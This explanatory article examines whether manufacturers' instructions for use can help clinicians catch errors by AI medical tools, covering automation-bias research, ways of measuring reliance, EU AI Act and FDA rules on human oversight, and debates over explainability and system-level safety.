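# Can instructions for use enable clinicians to tell when an AI medical tool is wrong?

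## AI medical tools, their instructions and automation bias

AI medical tools are programs that analyse a patient's data and give a clinician a finding, a risk estimate or a suggested diagnosis. Most are advisory, so a clinician still makes the decision. Every tool is sometimes wrong. EU law relies on users to catch these errors with the help of the manufacturer's written information. That can only work if clinicians who have the information can tell wrong outputs from right ones. Researchers have studied versions of this problem since the 1990s, first with students in simulated cockpits and later with doctors.

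### Three kinds of tool

An image reader takes a scan, photograph or video feed and marks what it classes as abnormal. The clinician may see a box around part of a mammogram, a flag on a polyp during a colonoscopy, or a category from BI-RADS, the scale radiologists use to grade how suspicious a mammogram looks. Developers train these systems on images labelled by experts. Among AI medical tools, image readers have the best evidence of benefit. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning (Sánchez, 2026), reports that a randomized trial in Swedish breast screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without. An image reader can also mark harmless tissue or miss a cancer. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* warns that it can produce a confident estimate of low cancer risk even when an image is unlike those in its training data. Skin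 cancer detectors, for instance, may work less well on darker skin.

A risk score turns a patient's record into a number, and an alert appears when the number crosses a threshold. Hundreds of US hospitals used one such score, the Epic Sepsis Model, before anyone had tested it independently. When researchers compared its alerts with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians had not noticed, and Sánchez points out that they could hardly have done so, since they see alerts one patient at a time. Scores can also be wrong because of what a model learns from past patients. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* (Holm, Stanton and Bartlett, 2021) describes a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. Hospitals routinely sent those patients to intensive care, so more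 of them survived, and the model learned that they tended to survive without taking the intensive care into account.

A clinician using a language model to suggest diagnoses types in a case and gets back fluent prose, often a ranked list of possible diagnoses with reasons. The typical error is a confabulation, an invented statement that reads as smoothly as a true one. Experts graded descriptions of 184 diseases written by GPT-4, a model from 2023, and judged 56% good enough for teaching and 15.8% inadequate. Current models are much stronger, but their mistakes are still written in the same confident prose. Sánchez suggests that this makes them harder to check than AI tools that read images, because a radiologist can look again at a marked region in seconds, while checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one. No trial in the review tested this hypothesis.

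With all these tools, how easily a clinician can spot an error depends on where it starts. Holm and colleagues separate errors in the patient data from errors that arise inside the system when the data are correct and complete. A clinician who knows the patient may spot a wrong entry in the record. An internal error is harder to spot, because modern systems weigh features of the data that nobody can put into words. Older decision-support systems often used explicit rules that anyone could read, such as recommending a chest X-ray for a patient with a high temperature and green sputum.

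### Who writes the instructions and who receives them

The European Union's law on medical devices, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), defines instructions for use as the information a manufacturer provides to tell users a device's intended purpose, its proper use and any precautions. The intended purpose is the use the manufacturer has declared in the instructions, on the label, in sales material or in the clinical evaluation. A user is any healthcare professional or lay person who uses the device.

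The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI systems, divides the roles differently. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the online text of the Act's definitions, defines a provider as the person or body that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. For a medical device, that is usually the manufacturer. A deployer is the person or body that uses the system under its authority, and the provider supplies the instructions to inform the deployer. When a hospital buys an image reader, the hospital is the deployer and the radiologist it employs is the user. A self-employed family doctor who buys the same tool is both. In the hospital, the instructions can reach a purchasing office or an IT department but not the radiologist.

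The European Commission's *Article 13*, on transparency, lists what these instructions must contain for a high-risk system, the category with the heaviest duties. They must state the intended purpose, the expected accuracy and how the provider measured it, known circumstances that may change that accuracy and, where appropriate, facts about the training data and performance for particular groups of people. They must also cover human oversight measures, hardware needs and maintenance.

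Nearly all of this is model-level information, or facts about the tool as a whole. Case-level information concerns one output for one patient: a confidence score, a heat map showing which part of an image drove the result, or a warning that a scan is too blurred to read. Instructions can explain how to read a heat map, but the tool produces the heat map only when it analyses a case.

Holm and colleagues imagine an emergency doctor who has both kinds of information. She is junior and busy, her patient has chest pain, and her department's guideline directs her to use an AI system. She knows that the system is more accurate than the average cardiologist, which is model-level information. For this patient, it displays a 76% likelihood of condition A, 13% for condition B and 11% for a group of rarer conditions, which is case-level information. Condition A fits the symptoms, so she treats for it.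 But the patient has one of the rarer conditions, for which that treatment is dangerous. Everything she knew about the system may still have been true, and the percentages may have been sound.

### Automation bias

Her mistake is a standard example of what automation bias can lead to. Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated output and to discount, or never look for, evidence against it. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) defines it as the tendency to over-rely on automation. The bias produces two kinds of error.

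A commission error is acting on a wrong output. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms that software had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and in 10% they gave unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

An omission error occurs when a clinician misses a problem because the system did not flag it. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Sánchez reports that their median detection rate for cancers the AI had not marked was 71% when they worked alone and 39% with the AI.

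The idea of automation bias comes from aviation. In the 1990s Kathleen Mosier, working with NASA's Ames Research Center, and psychologists at the University of Illinois at Chicago studied how automated aids affect the people who monitor them. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on five experiments, describes one in which 80 students flew a simplified flight simulator, tracking a target with a joystick while watching a map and a set of gauges. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. These students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right. During 100 events, the aid gave no prompt for six that needed a response, and it gave a wrong directive on six occasions.

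Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not announce, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aided group also followed an average of 3.92 of the aid's six wrong directives, although the correct readings were on the screen. Across all the events, however, students with the aid responded correctly to an average of 88.67, compared with 83.68 for students without it. Studies in this literature usually find that a tool improves average performance but causes new errors where it fails, so average results show little about whether users can tell when it is wrong.

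The students underrated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it actually announced 94%. Students made more errors if they believed that following the aid made their answers more accurate, or if they felt that it had taken over responsibility for monitoring. These are correlations among only 39 people, so they are weak evidence.

In three further experiments, participants did not have to look for contrary evidence. They read that a computer and a set of gauges disagreed in an aeroplane, a car or a nuclear plant. For each choice, they saw the reliability of both sources as percentages and picked one to follow. They showed no general preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that people act before looking for contrary evidence, rather than examining it and dismissing it. This is plausible, but participants also had no joystick to hold and nothing else to watch, so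 the display was not the only thing that had changed.

Medical researchers took up the concept later. Goddard's doctoral thesis, *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (2012), reviewed 74 studies from aviation, healthcare and other fields. Few of them set out to measure how wrong advice affected users' decisions, and many reported the effect only in passing. Much of the older clinical evidence concerns electrocardiogram software, programs that mark suspicious areas on images, and diagnostic programs of the 1990s. Goddard dates the term "automation bias" to 1999, which is too late, because Skitka's report describes four years of work on automation bias and cites joint papers with Mosier from 1994 onwards.

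The simplest explanation for automation bias is that accepting an answer on a screen takes less work than producing one. Another is that people believe the machine is superior. Goddard suggests that the strongest driver may be trusting a system more than its reliability justifies, and found that people rely on advice more when they doubt their own judgement. But the bias may not be specific to machines. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert, and their accuracy fell to a similar extent in both cases.

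Workload is the third candidate. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) links having several tasks at once to complacency, a related lapse in which people stop monitoring a system that is usually right. Findings on time pressure are less clear. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, half of them under time pressure. Time pressure made the experts rely more on the AI and made their errors larger, but they did not abandon correct estimates more often.

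### Measuring reliance

Appropriate reliance means accepting an AI tool's correct outputs and rejecting its wrong ones. Over-reliance is accepting wrong outputs, and under-reliance is rejecting correct ones. A clinician who accepts every output from a tool that is right 95% of the time will score 95% on a simple count of correct answers but catch none of the tool's errors.

Most of the experiments are vignette studies, in which clinicians judge cases from written descriptions or images instead of treating patients. A complete design measures accuracy with right advice, with wrong advice and with no advice. Studies often lack the no-advice condition, which is needed to estimate how many errors the wrong advice caused. If doctors get 70 of 100 hard cases wrong after wrong advice, and the same doctors get 55 wrong with no advice, the advice accounts for only 15 of the errors.

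In one randomized trial in the review by Sánchez, 44 physicians worked through six vignettes with suggestions from a language model. For some of the physicians, the researchers had planted serious errors in the suggestions for three of the vignettes. These physicians reasoned less accurately than those who received the model's unaltered suggestions, but the trial cannot show whether they also did worse than they would have with no model. Leaving out right advice causes a different problem, because a clinician who detects errors then looks the same as one who ignores the tool altogether. A study that includes no wrong advice can measure only the tool's benefit.

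Another method is to record each clinician's answer before and after the advice. Researchers look for switches from right to wrong, which they call negative consultations. Goddard regards these switches as the clearest measure of automation bias, because a doctor who gives a wrong answer after wrong advice may have held that answer before seeing the advice. In the experiment in Goddard's thesis, 26 general practitioners prescribed for 20 simulated patients, saw advice that was right 70% of the time, and could then change their prescription. They switched from wrong to right in 13.1% of the 520 cases and from right to wrong in 5.2%, a net gain of about 8 percentage points.

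The 5.2% is a share of all cases, but only 156 of them came with wrong advice. Doctors switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 27 of those 156 cases, or 17%. If they were right beforehand in about half of those cases, as they were overall, then wrong advice led them to abandon roughly a third of their correct answers. All of these figures describe the same behaviour, and studies differ in which one they report.

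Before-and-after designs also have weaknesses. People who commit to an answer before seeing the AI's advice may be less influenced by it, but in daily work the output is often on the screen from the start. Rosbach and colleagues left two weeks between the unaided and aided readings, which reduces the influence of memory, but some estimates would probably have changed in that time even without AI.

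Where the answer is a number, researchers can also measure how far people move towards the advice. The weight of advice is

(F − I) / (A − I)

where I is the initial estimate, A the advice and F the final judgement. A pathologist who first estimates 40% tumour cells, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50% has a weight of advice of 0.5. Zero means that the advice had no effect, and 1 means full adoption. The measure captures influence only: a weight of 0.5 is helpful when the AI is right and harmful when it is badly wrong.

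The net effect on patients depends on how often the tool is right. If r is the share of cases with right advice, the change in accuracy is r × (gain when right) − (1 − r) × (loss when wrong). With a gain of 10 points and a loss of 40, a tool that is right 80% of the time leaves accuracy unchanged, while one that is right 95% of the time adds 7.5 points. Experimenters include errors far more often than working tools make them (12 in 40 mammograms in one study Sánchez describes), because they would otherwise need enormous numbers of cases. Their results therefore estimate the loss when a wrong output appears, not the total harm in a clinic. Even that estimate may be too low for a very good tool, since several of the studies Goddard reviewed found people less watchful when a system was highly but not perfectly reliable.

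## How the law relies on informed clinicians

A wrong output does little harm if the clinician rejects it, and both EU and US law rely on clinicians to do so. Under the EU's AI Act, the informed user is one of several safeguards on a product that regulators already control. In US law, a doctor's ability to review a recommendation can be part of the reason the regulator does not treat the software as a medical device. Both approaches rest on the assumption that well-informed professionals protect patients, and there are good arguments for that view.

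### The case for the informed clinician

Doctors already depend on products whose workings they cannot inspect. They often prescribe drugs without knowing exactly how the drugs work, relying on labels that list doses, side effects and which patients should not take them. They order blood tests knowing that some results will be false. By this reasoning, an AI tool is another such product, and a trained professional can use it safely with the right written information.

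A test's error rates can change what a doctor does for a particular patient. Suppose a tool flags 90% of people who have a disease and wrongly flags 10% of people who do not. If the doctor thinks a patient has an even chance of having the disease, a flag raises that chance to 90%. If the doctor thinks the chance is 2%, the same flag raises it to only about 16%, and another test makes more sense than treatment. The calculation needs a reasonable starting estimate and error rates that hold for patients like this one. It also goes wrong if the doctor based the starting estimate on symptoms that the tool has already counted.

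A clinician also knows things that the software does not. A patient may mention that she stopped taking her tablets last week, or look much sicker than her blood results suggest. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates drugs and medical devices. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), its guidance on which programs count as devices, likewise describes clinicians who weigh a recommendation along with other facts they know. For instance, a hospital doctor who knew why pneumonia patients with asthma tended to survive would have good reason to ignore the model that rated them low-risk.

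This argument is strongest where the clinician has information that the tool lacks. It is weaker for tools that read images, such as mammograms, because the radiologist and the software work from the same image. The radiologist's second reading is useful only if it is independent of the software's.

Finally, someone must have the authority to reject an AI system's output, or a wrong treatment could go ahead even after a doctor had spotted the mistake. In its 2024 policy paper *Deployment of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, the Standing Committee of European Doctors (CPME), which represents national medical associations, says doctors should make the final decision and be free to disagree with an AI system without repercussions. It also expects doctors who understand a system's strengths and limits to find it easier to trust their own judgement when they feel pressure to comply. Experiments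 can test this prediction. Overriding also carries a risk, since a doctor who rejects a correct output may harm the patient.

### The chain of duties in the AI Act

The AI Act turns this view into duties for providers and deployers. Its high-risk rules cover AI tools that are medical devices, or safety components of them, if device law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. Four articles matter most, and each depends on the one before it. A hypothetical example is an image reader that misses more cancers on scans from one older type of scanner.

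Article 13 puts the first duty on the provider, which must write the instructions for use. In the example, the provider must disclose the scanner problem because it is a known circumstance that affects accuracy. The European Commission's text of the article also requires the provider to describe any foreseeable misuse that could endanger health, and any changes to the system that it planned before the first official assessment. But if the provider never tested the tool on older scanners, it may not know about the problem, in which case the hospital will not learn of it from the instructions.

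The instructions must be concise, complete, correct and clear, but a complete account of a complicated product may not be concise. They must also be comprehensible "to deployers", so a text that a hospital's physicists understand might satisfy the wording even if its radiologists do not understand it. Article 13 requires the system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output. However, under its list of what the instructions must contain, the provider must describe the tool's ability to explain its outputs only "where applicable", and nothing in the list requires the provider to show a confidence score or a warning for each patient.

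The European Commission's *Article 14*, on human oversight, covers design as well as information. The provider must build the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build a safeguard into the product, such as a warning whenever a scan comes from the older machine, or identify a measure for the hospital to carry out, such as having a radiologist read those scans without the AI. The hospital learns of the second kind of measure from the instructions, so Article 13 requires the provider to describe oversight measures there. Oversight is meant particularly for risks that remain after the provider has met the other requirements. Device law similarly ranks information for users below safer design.

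Article 14 also lists what the person overseeing the system must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and watch for malfunctions and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard or reverse its output
- stop the system safely

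The item on automation bias asks only that users be aware of it. A radiologist who knows about the bias may still accept a wrong result at the end of a long list. Article 14 does not limit how often users may follow wrong outputs, or require the provider to measure how often they do. The rules are stricter for remote biometric identification, the use of AI to recognise people at a distance. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for fields such as policing and border control. There is no equivalent rule for medical tools.

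The hospital, as the deployer, then has its own duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. It must use the system according to its instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. In the example, the hospital must ensure that scans from the older machine reach a radiologist who knows about the problem and has the authority to reject the AI's reading. She presumably also needs enough time, but the article lets deployers organise their own resources and sets no staffing levels or reading times.

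The hospital must also monitor the system on the basis of the instructions. If the hospital has reason to think the tool may be dangerous even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. Monitoring could catch a problem the provider missed, but only if someone compares the tool's outputs with what later happened to patients, as researchers did for the Epic Sepsis Model.

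Article 4 underlies all of this by addressing AI literacy, the general knowledge people need to use AI sensibly. It applies to providers and deployers of any AI system, high-risk or not. For example, a radiologist who reads that a tool's sensitivity falls from 90% to 75% on older scanners needs to know that sensitivity is the share of cancers the tool finds. VDE, a German technology association, goes further and uses Article 4 to interpret the "competence" in Article 26.

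The chain could work well for the older scanner, because the provider can describe the problem and the radiologist can see which machine produced the scan. It helps much less when the tool misses a cancer on an ordinary scan for no obvious reason. The radiologist may learn from the instructions that this happens with one cancer in ten, but she still has to find the cancer herself. None of the four articles requires anyone to test whether clinicians who received the instructions and training catch more wrong outputs than those who did not.

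### The position after July 2026

Most of the chain does not yet apply to medical devices. The EU has postponed Articles 13, 14 and 26 of the AI Act for AI in medical devices until 2 August 2028, a year later than the original Act provided. It did so through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026, Official Journal of the European Union), in force since 27 July 2026. The main reasons the legislators gave were that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up authorities to enforce the rules. Until August 2028, device law governs the instructions for a medical AI tool.

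Many tools will stay outside the new duties even after that date. The regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. The exemption covers a type and model of system, so a hospital could buy a new copy in 2029 of an image reader first sold in 2027. If the design had not changed, neither the manufacturer nor the hospital would have to meet the high-risk requirements. Systems intended for use by public authorities, which could include tools made for public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030.

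Article 4 already applies, but it is now weaker. It originally required providers and deployers to do their best to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff (quoted in *Article 4 AI literacy*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). They must now take measures to help staff develop AI literacy, but need not guarantee any specific level for any individual. According to the preamble in the Official Journal of the European Union, a strict duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller ones.

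The change may be smaller in practice than it looks, because the European Commission had already advised that the old Article 4 did not oblige organisations to measure what their employees knew about AI. But it is now harder to argue that a hospital broke the law because a particular doctor knew too little. Article 26 still requires the people who oversee high-risk systems to have the "necessary" competence and training. If VDE is right to tie that competence to Article 4, the weaker literacy duty might lower the standard, but the more natural reading is that Article 26 sets a separate, higher standard.

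The Commission can also limit the AI Act's requirements for providers, including those in Articles 13 and 14, where device law gives equal or better protection, as long as overall protection does not fall. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify how in delegated acts, which are supplementary rules that it makes under powers in the main law. Device law already requires instructions for use, so it clearly overlaps with Article 13. The overlap is less clear for automation bias, because the 2017 device regulation requires manufacturers to reduce errors in use but does not mention automation bias. The Commission cannot limit Article 26 in this way, so hospitals could keep their full duty to carry out the provider's oversight measures while the provider's own duties come partly from device law.

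In December 2025 the Commission proposed a larger change. Its revision of the Medical Device Regulation would move medical devices from one of the AI Act's two lists of existing product laws, Section A, to the other, Section B. Products under the laws in Section A must meet the Act's requirements directly. Almost none of the Act applies directly to products under the laws in Section B, and similar requirements are supposed to be added to those laws instead. The revision had not become law when Parliament and the Council adopted the July regulation, which moved machinery to Section B but left medical devices in Section A.

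The new rules for machinery suggest what such a move could mean. The Commission must write the AI Act's design and information requirements, including those in Articles 13 and 14, into machinery law, but the list of provisions to carry over does not include Article 26. If medical devices followed the same route, manufacturers would still have to supply instructions and design their devices for human oversight, but the AI Act would no longer require hospitals to assign trained people to oversee them.

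### Independent review in US law

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some clinical software from the legal definition of a medical device. To be excluded, a program must meet four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must work with medical information, such as laboratory results and clinical guidelines. It must support a health professional's decision about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease. It must also be intended to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, rather than rely primarily on them.

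Software that reads medical images does not meet the first criterion, so it remains a device. The fourth criterion matters most for risk scores and language models, and it depends on what the developer intends. The developer must design and label the product so that clinicians can review its recommendations, regardless of how many actually do.

The FDA issued its current guidance on these criteria on 29 January 2026, replacing a version from three weeks earlier. The guidance is not binding, and developers may use other methods if they still make independent review possible. It recommends that the software or its labelling should include:

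- the intended use, users and patients
- the data that the software needs, how to obtain them and how good they must be
- a plain-language description of how the developer built and validated the algorithm, including its general method, the data behind it and the results of clinical studies

The FDA also recommends that the output show relevant facts about the patient and anything unknown or suspect, such as missing or corrupted data. It advises developers to put the information most relevant to the decision first so that they do not overload clinicians.

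How much it helps a doctor to see the basis for a recommendation depends on the software. In one of the FDA's examples, a program applies practice guidelines to list treatments for a patient with end-stage kidney disease. A doctor can check whether the recommendation follows from the guideline and the patient's results, so checking the basis comes close to checking the answer. The FDA assumes here that the doctor has enough time and training to understand the guideline. A model trained on thousands of patient records may have no guideline for her to check. She can learn how the developer trained and tested it, and whether the patients were similar to her own, but this mostly describes the model in general rather than its recommendation for her patient. A warning that a laboratory value is missing would help her with one kind of error, but not if the data were complete and the model gave them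 the wrong weight.

At a public briefing, which the FDA published as *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official said that language models, too, may meet the fourth criterion if they sufficiently enable a professional to review the basis for their recommendations. If Sánchez is right that checking a suggested diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one, a proper review could take almost as long as working without the tool.

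The FDA also argues that automation bias gets worse in urgent situations, because users have too little time to consider other information. It cites a 2004 conference paper, but the later pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues had more mixed results. The policy does not really depend on this psychological claim, because a doctor who has no time to review a recommendation cannot review it independently.

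For this reason, software intended for critical, time-sensitive decisions, such as a program that raises an alarm for sepsis or stroke, fails the fourth criterion and remains a device. The FDA also gives the example of a program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart attacks and similar events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The agency does not intend to enforce device rules against that program, but it would regulate a version that predicted an event in the next 24 hours. At the briefing, the official added that 24 hours is not a fixed limit, and that use in acute care does not by itself make a program a device.

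The 2026 guidance also puts more weight on the fourth criterion. A program that gives a single risk score or one specific recommendation fails the third criterion, because the FDA considers this a directive rather than support. But the agency now says it will not enforce device rules if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other criteria. Time pressure used to count under both the third and fourth criteria, but now counts only under the fourth. If a program suggests a single antibiotic from a patient's symptoms and history, enforcement therefore depends largely on whether the doctor can review the suggestion.

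Developers have little of the evidence they need for this. According to the guidance, some may have to run usability tests to find out whether their product meets the criterion. The FDA had no specific recommendations when asked at the briefing which tests would be suitable, but it may request results if it doubts that a product qualifies.

### What European doctors ask for

The doctors' group CPME wants providers to explain in the instructions how a system allows for human oversight, which aspects of it change over time, and how people can control those changes. It also asks for the system's precision, confidence and error percentages, and advice on adjusting the system to keep it fair and accurate. It supports model cards, which are short standard documents about a model's training, data and performance. Much of this matches Article 13, though CPME's list includes technical settings that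 few clinicians could interpret.

CPME wants AI to be part of basic medical education, specialist training and continuing professional development, with regular courses for practising doctors during working hours. Article 4 was less specific than this even before the 2026 amendment. CPME also points out that doctors have no spare time to search for good AI systems, and that nobody in healthcare currently has the job of doing it for them.

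CPME does not think better instructions and training will be enough. It warns that individual users often cannot recognise the limitations or biases behind an AI output, and that many systems keep changing while in use. It therefore asks for certification of AI software and continuous monitoring at national and European level. It also wants the healthcare organisation that adopted the system, possibly together with the developer, to be responsible for errors arising from AI use. This is hard to reconcile with its demand that doctors be responsible for the final decision. The two positions are consistent only if doctors answer for errors they could reasonably have noticed, and somebody else answers for errors that no doctor could have seen in a single case.

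## Rival views of what protects patients

Better instructions do not help a patient whose doctor could not have seen the AI's error. Critics of the present arrangement start from this problem but propose different remedies. Some want every output to come with a reason that a clinician can check. Others want manufacturers, hospitals and regulators to remove errors before they reach a clinician. Still others would stop asking clinicians and AI to do the same task together, partly because clinicians also reject a lot of the AI's good advice. Most of these critics would keep instructions for use but expect less of them.

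### A reason for each output

A doctor may know that a tool is right 90% of the time without knowing whether it is right about a particular patient. Supporters of explanation argue that she could check the tool's output if she could see the reasons for it. For example, one model rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. If its output had listed asthma as a reason for the low score, most doctors would have seen that something was wrong. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes another tool, which had learned to recognise the physical surroundings of one hospital instead of patients' symptoms. A list of the features behind each output might have exposed that mistake too.

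Another argument concerns autonomy. Hildt (2025) notes in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* that a doctor who cannot see how a tool reached its answer can only decide whether to rely on it. To check a result, she needs a local explanation, meaning the reasons behind that one output.

Developers can provide local explanations in two ways. They can build a model simple enough to follow, such as a short decision tree, so that the explanation is the calculation itself, or they can keep a complex model and add a second method that estimates afterwards which features mattered. One such method, LIME, hides parts of a scan, records how the output changes, and fits a simple model to the results. This simple model is an approximation of the original that holds only for inputs close to that scan.

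Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that current explanation methods fail to do what their supporters most want. According to an MIT News summary, the methods can describe broadly how a system works, but their explanations of individual decisions are unreliable or superficial. Ghassemi and colleagues advise against requiring explanations for clinical use and would rather have developers test models thoroughly, both on their own data and on data from elsewhere.

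An added explanation can mislead a doctor by misdescribing what the model did. Even an accurate explanation may not help. A heat map may correctly show that a tool relied on the lower left lung, without showing whether it detected pneumonia there or a fault in the image. The doctor still has to read that part of the scan herself. Hildt describes a study in which three neural networks sorted brain scans by stage of dementia, each with an accuracy above 82%. The explanation method LIME highlighted partly different brain regions for each network. This does not prove the explanations wrong, because the networks may have relied on different regions, but a doctor who saw only one of the maps would not know that the others differed.

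In a 2021 *Science* article, Babic and colleagues called the result "ersatz understanding", a false impression of knowing how the model works. HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* quotes the phrase. Where reasons matter, Babic and colleagues would use simple models from the start and accept some loss of accuracy for the sake of a fair procedure.

The same trade could make sense for safety. Suppose a complex tool is right in 95 of 100 cases and doctors catch none of its errors, so five patients get a wrong result. A simpler tool is right in 92 cases, but doctors can follow its reasoning and catch half of its errors, so four patients get a wrong result. The simpler tool is safer, as long as doctors do not also reject correct outputs. This trade is more realistic for a risk score based on a few measurements than for an image reader, because the best image readers are neural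 networks that nobody can follow step by step.

Experiments are needed to show whether doctors would catch half the errors. Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI*, conclude from earlier research that explanations reduce over-reliance only when they make checking easier than blind acceptance. In a *Nature Medicine* study reported in HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*, clinicians resisted wrong advice best when they saw no explanation. The testing that Ghassemi and colleagues prefer protects patients earlier, by keeping poor tools out of the clinic, but it would not help a doctor find the wrong output either.

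### Safety built into the system

Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024), in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, argue that human vigilance is too unreliable to be the main safeguard. They still want clinicians to watch for errors, and they suggest ways to design tools and work to make this more effective.

The psychological argument is that reliable machines make people complacent. A radiologist who reads 50 scans a day with a tool that is wrong once in 500 would meet an average of one error every ten working days, and nothing would distinguish it from the other 499 outputs. A more accurate tool would make errors rarer and probably harder to catch. AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare quality, points out that hospitals often introduce AI to reduce clinicians' mental effort, and clinicians get that benefit partly by checking less carefully.

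Even a doctor who spots an error may have reasons to go along with it. Toro-Tobon (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, gives the example of an endocrinologist who sees a harmless cyst in a patient's thyroid that an AI tool flags as highly suspicious. Accepting the flag may lead to an unnecessary biopsy, but if she overrides it, she has to document and justify her decision, and she may be liable if the tool turns out to be right. More information about the tool would not remove the pressure to accept the flag. Christopher Myers, a business professor quoted in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025), calls the demands of assistive AI "an immense, almost superhuman, burden on physicians".

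Duke Health's *Comment* summarises an argument by van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen that oversight protects patients only if clinicians have knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and a practical way to intervene. Instructions for use can supply only the knowledge. Without the other three, oversight can become a formality. Abulibdeh (2026) argues in *Who's really in the loop?* that this often happens, as time pressure reduces reviews to quick approvals.

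Medical device law already ranks information below other safeguards. Annex I of the European Union's 2017 device regulation requires manufacturers to control risks in a fixed order, and ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, uses the same order. BSI's *Risk control in the third edition of ISO 14971* illustrates it with ordinary devices. The right-hand column below applies it to the image reader that misses more cancers on scans from an older machine.

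| Priority | Examples from BSI | The image reader |
|---|---|---|
| Safe design | A single-use device that nobody can reuse | Developers improve the model until the gap closes, or the software refuses scans from the older machine |
| Protective measures | Covers, barriers, alarms | A warning appears on every scan from the older machine |
| Information for safety, with training where appropriate | Warnings and instructions | The instructions state that the tool misses more cancers on these scans |

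A manufacturer can use all three, and must always tell users about the remaining risks. But it cannot rely on a warning in the instructions just because a safer design would be inconvenient. Annex I also requires manufacturers to reduce, as far as possible, the risk of user error from a device's ergonomics and the setting where people use it. If tired radiologists tend to accept wrong marks, the manufacturer should look at the screen layout before it adds a warning to the manual.

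According to BSI, manufacturers must also verify that their risk controls work. This appears to include warnings, so a manufacturer that relies on one should have evidence that it reduces the risk. If a risk is still too high and the benefits do not outweigh it, the manufacturer must change the device, abandon it or narrow its intended use.

This ranking supports the system-safety view well, but it does not show that information fails. It also helps less with errors that have no known cause. When an image reader misses a cancer on an ordinary scan, developers may have no particular fault to design out. They can improve the model as a whole and test how many errors remain, but testing cannot show which patients those errors will affect. Either something else catches the errors, or regulators accept them as they accept the side effects of a useful drug.

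Surveillance can reveal patterns that no single clinician sees. The European Union requires manufacturers to have a plan for collecting data on devices in use, comparing them with similar products and setting thresholds for reassessing the risks. Experts at the JAMA Summit want health systems to track AI tools much as regulators track drugs, according to Stanford Medicine (2025). However, complaints and incident reports depend on someone noticing a problem, which clinicians failed to do with the Epic Sepsis Model.

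The legal scholar Price, whose work The Regulatory Review summarises, describes a central layer of governance, such as the FDA, and a local one in hospitals. Both have gaps. Fewer than 5% of the AI systems that the FDA approved between 2012 and 2020 came with information on the racial make-up of their data. Hospitals would therefore often have had to test a tool on their own patients to find out whether it worked for all of them. *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, a 2026 article on the governance of such tools, notes that much of the work still falls to the individual clinician.

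### Whether rules can cure the bias

Some legal scholars doubt that a duty of human oversight can achieve what legislators expect. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents, and concluded from research on human behaviour that people cannot reliably do what these policies require. Police officers in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode risk assessment tools, but mainly to detain people whom the tools had recommended for release.

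Green's larger worry is that oversight rules make poor tools look acceptable and shift the blame to front-line staff. He proposes that an agency first justify its use of an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and then get public approval. For hospitals, this would mean testing the clinicians and the tool together before buying the tool.

His evidence comes mostly from courts, police and welfare offices, and it is not all negative. Child-welfare staff in one US county, for example, overrode many of their tool's errors. Doctors may also have better chances to learn, because a biopsy can show that the AI was wrong, while a judge who detains someone never finds out what that person would have done if released.

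Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, find that the Act misplaces the duty to raise awareness of automation bias. The duty falls on providers, who control the screen and the instructions. But research also links the bias to workload, training and the working environment, which hospitals control, and the Act's article on deployers does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that hospitals have a similar duty by implication. They also read Article 14 more strictly than its wording on awareness suggests. In their reading, a notice that nobody acts on would not be enough, because oversight must be effective.

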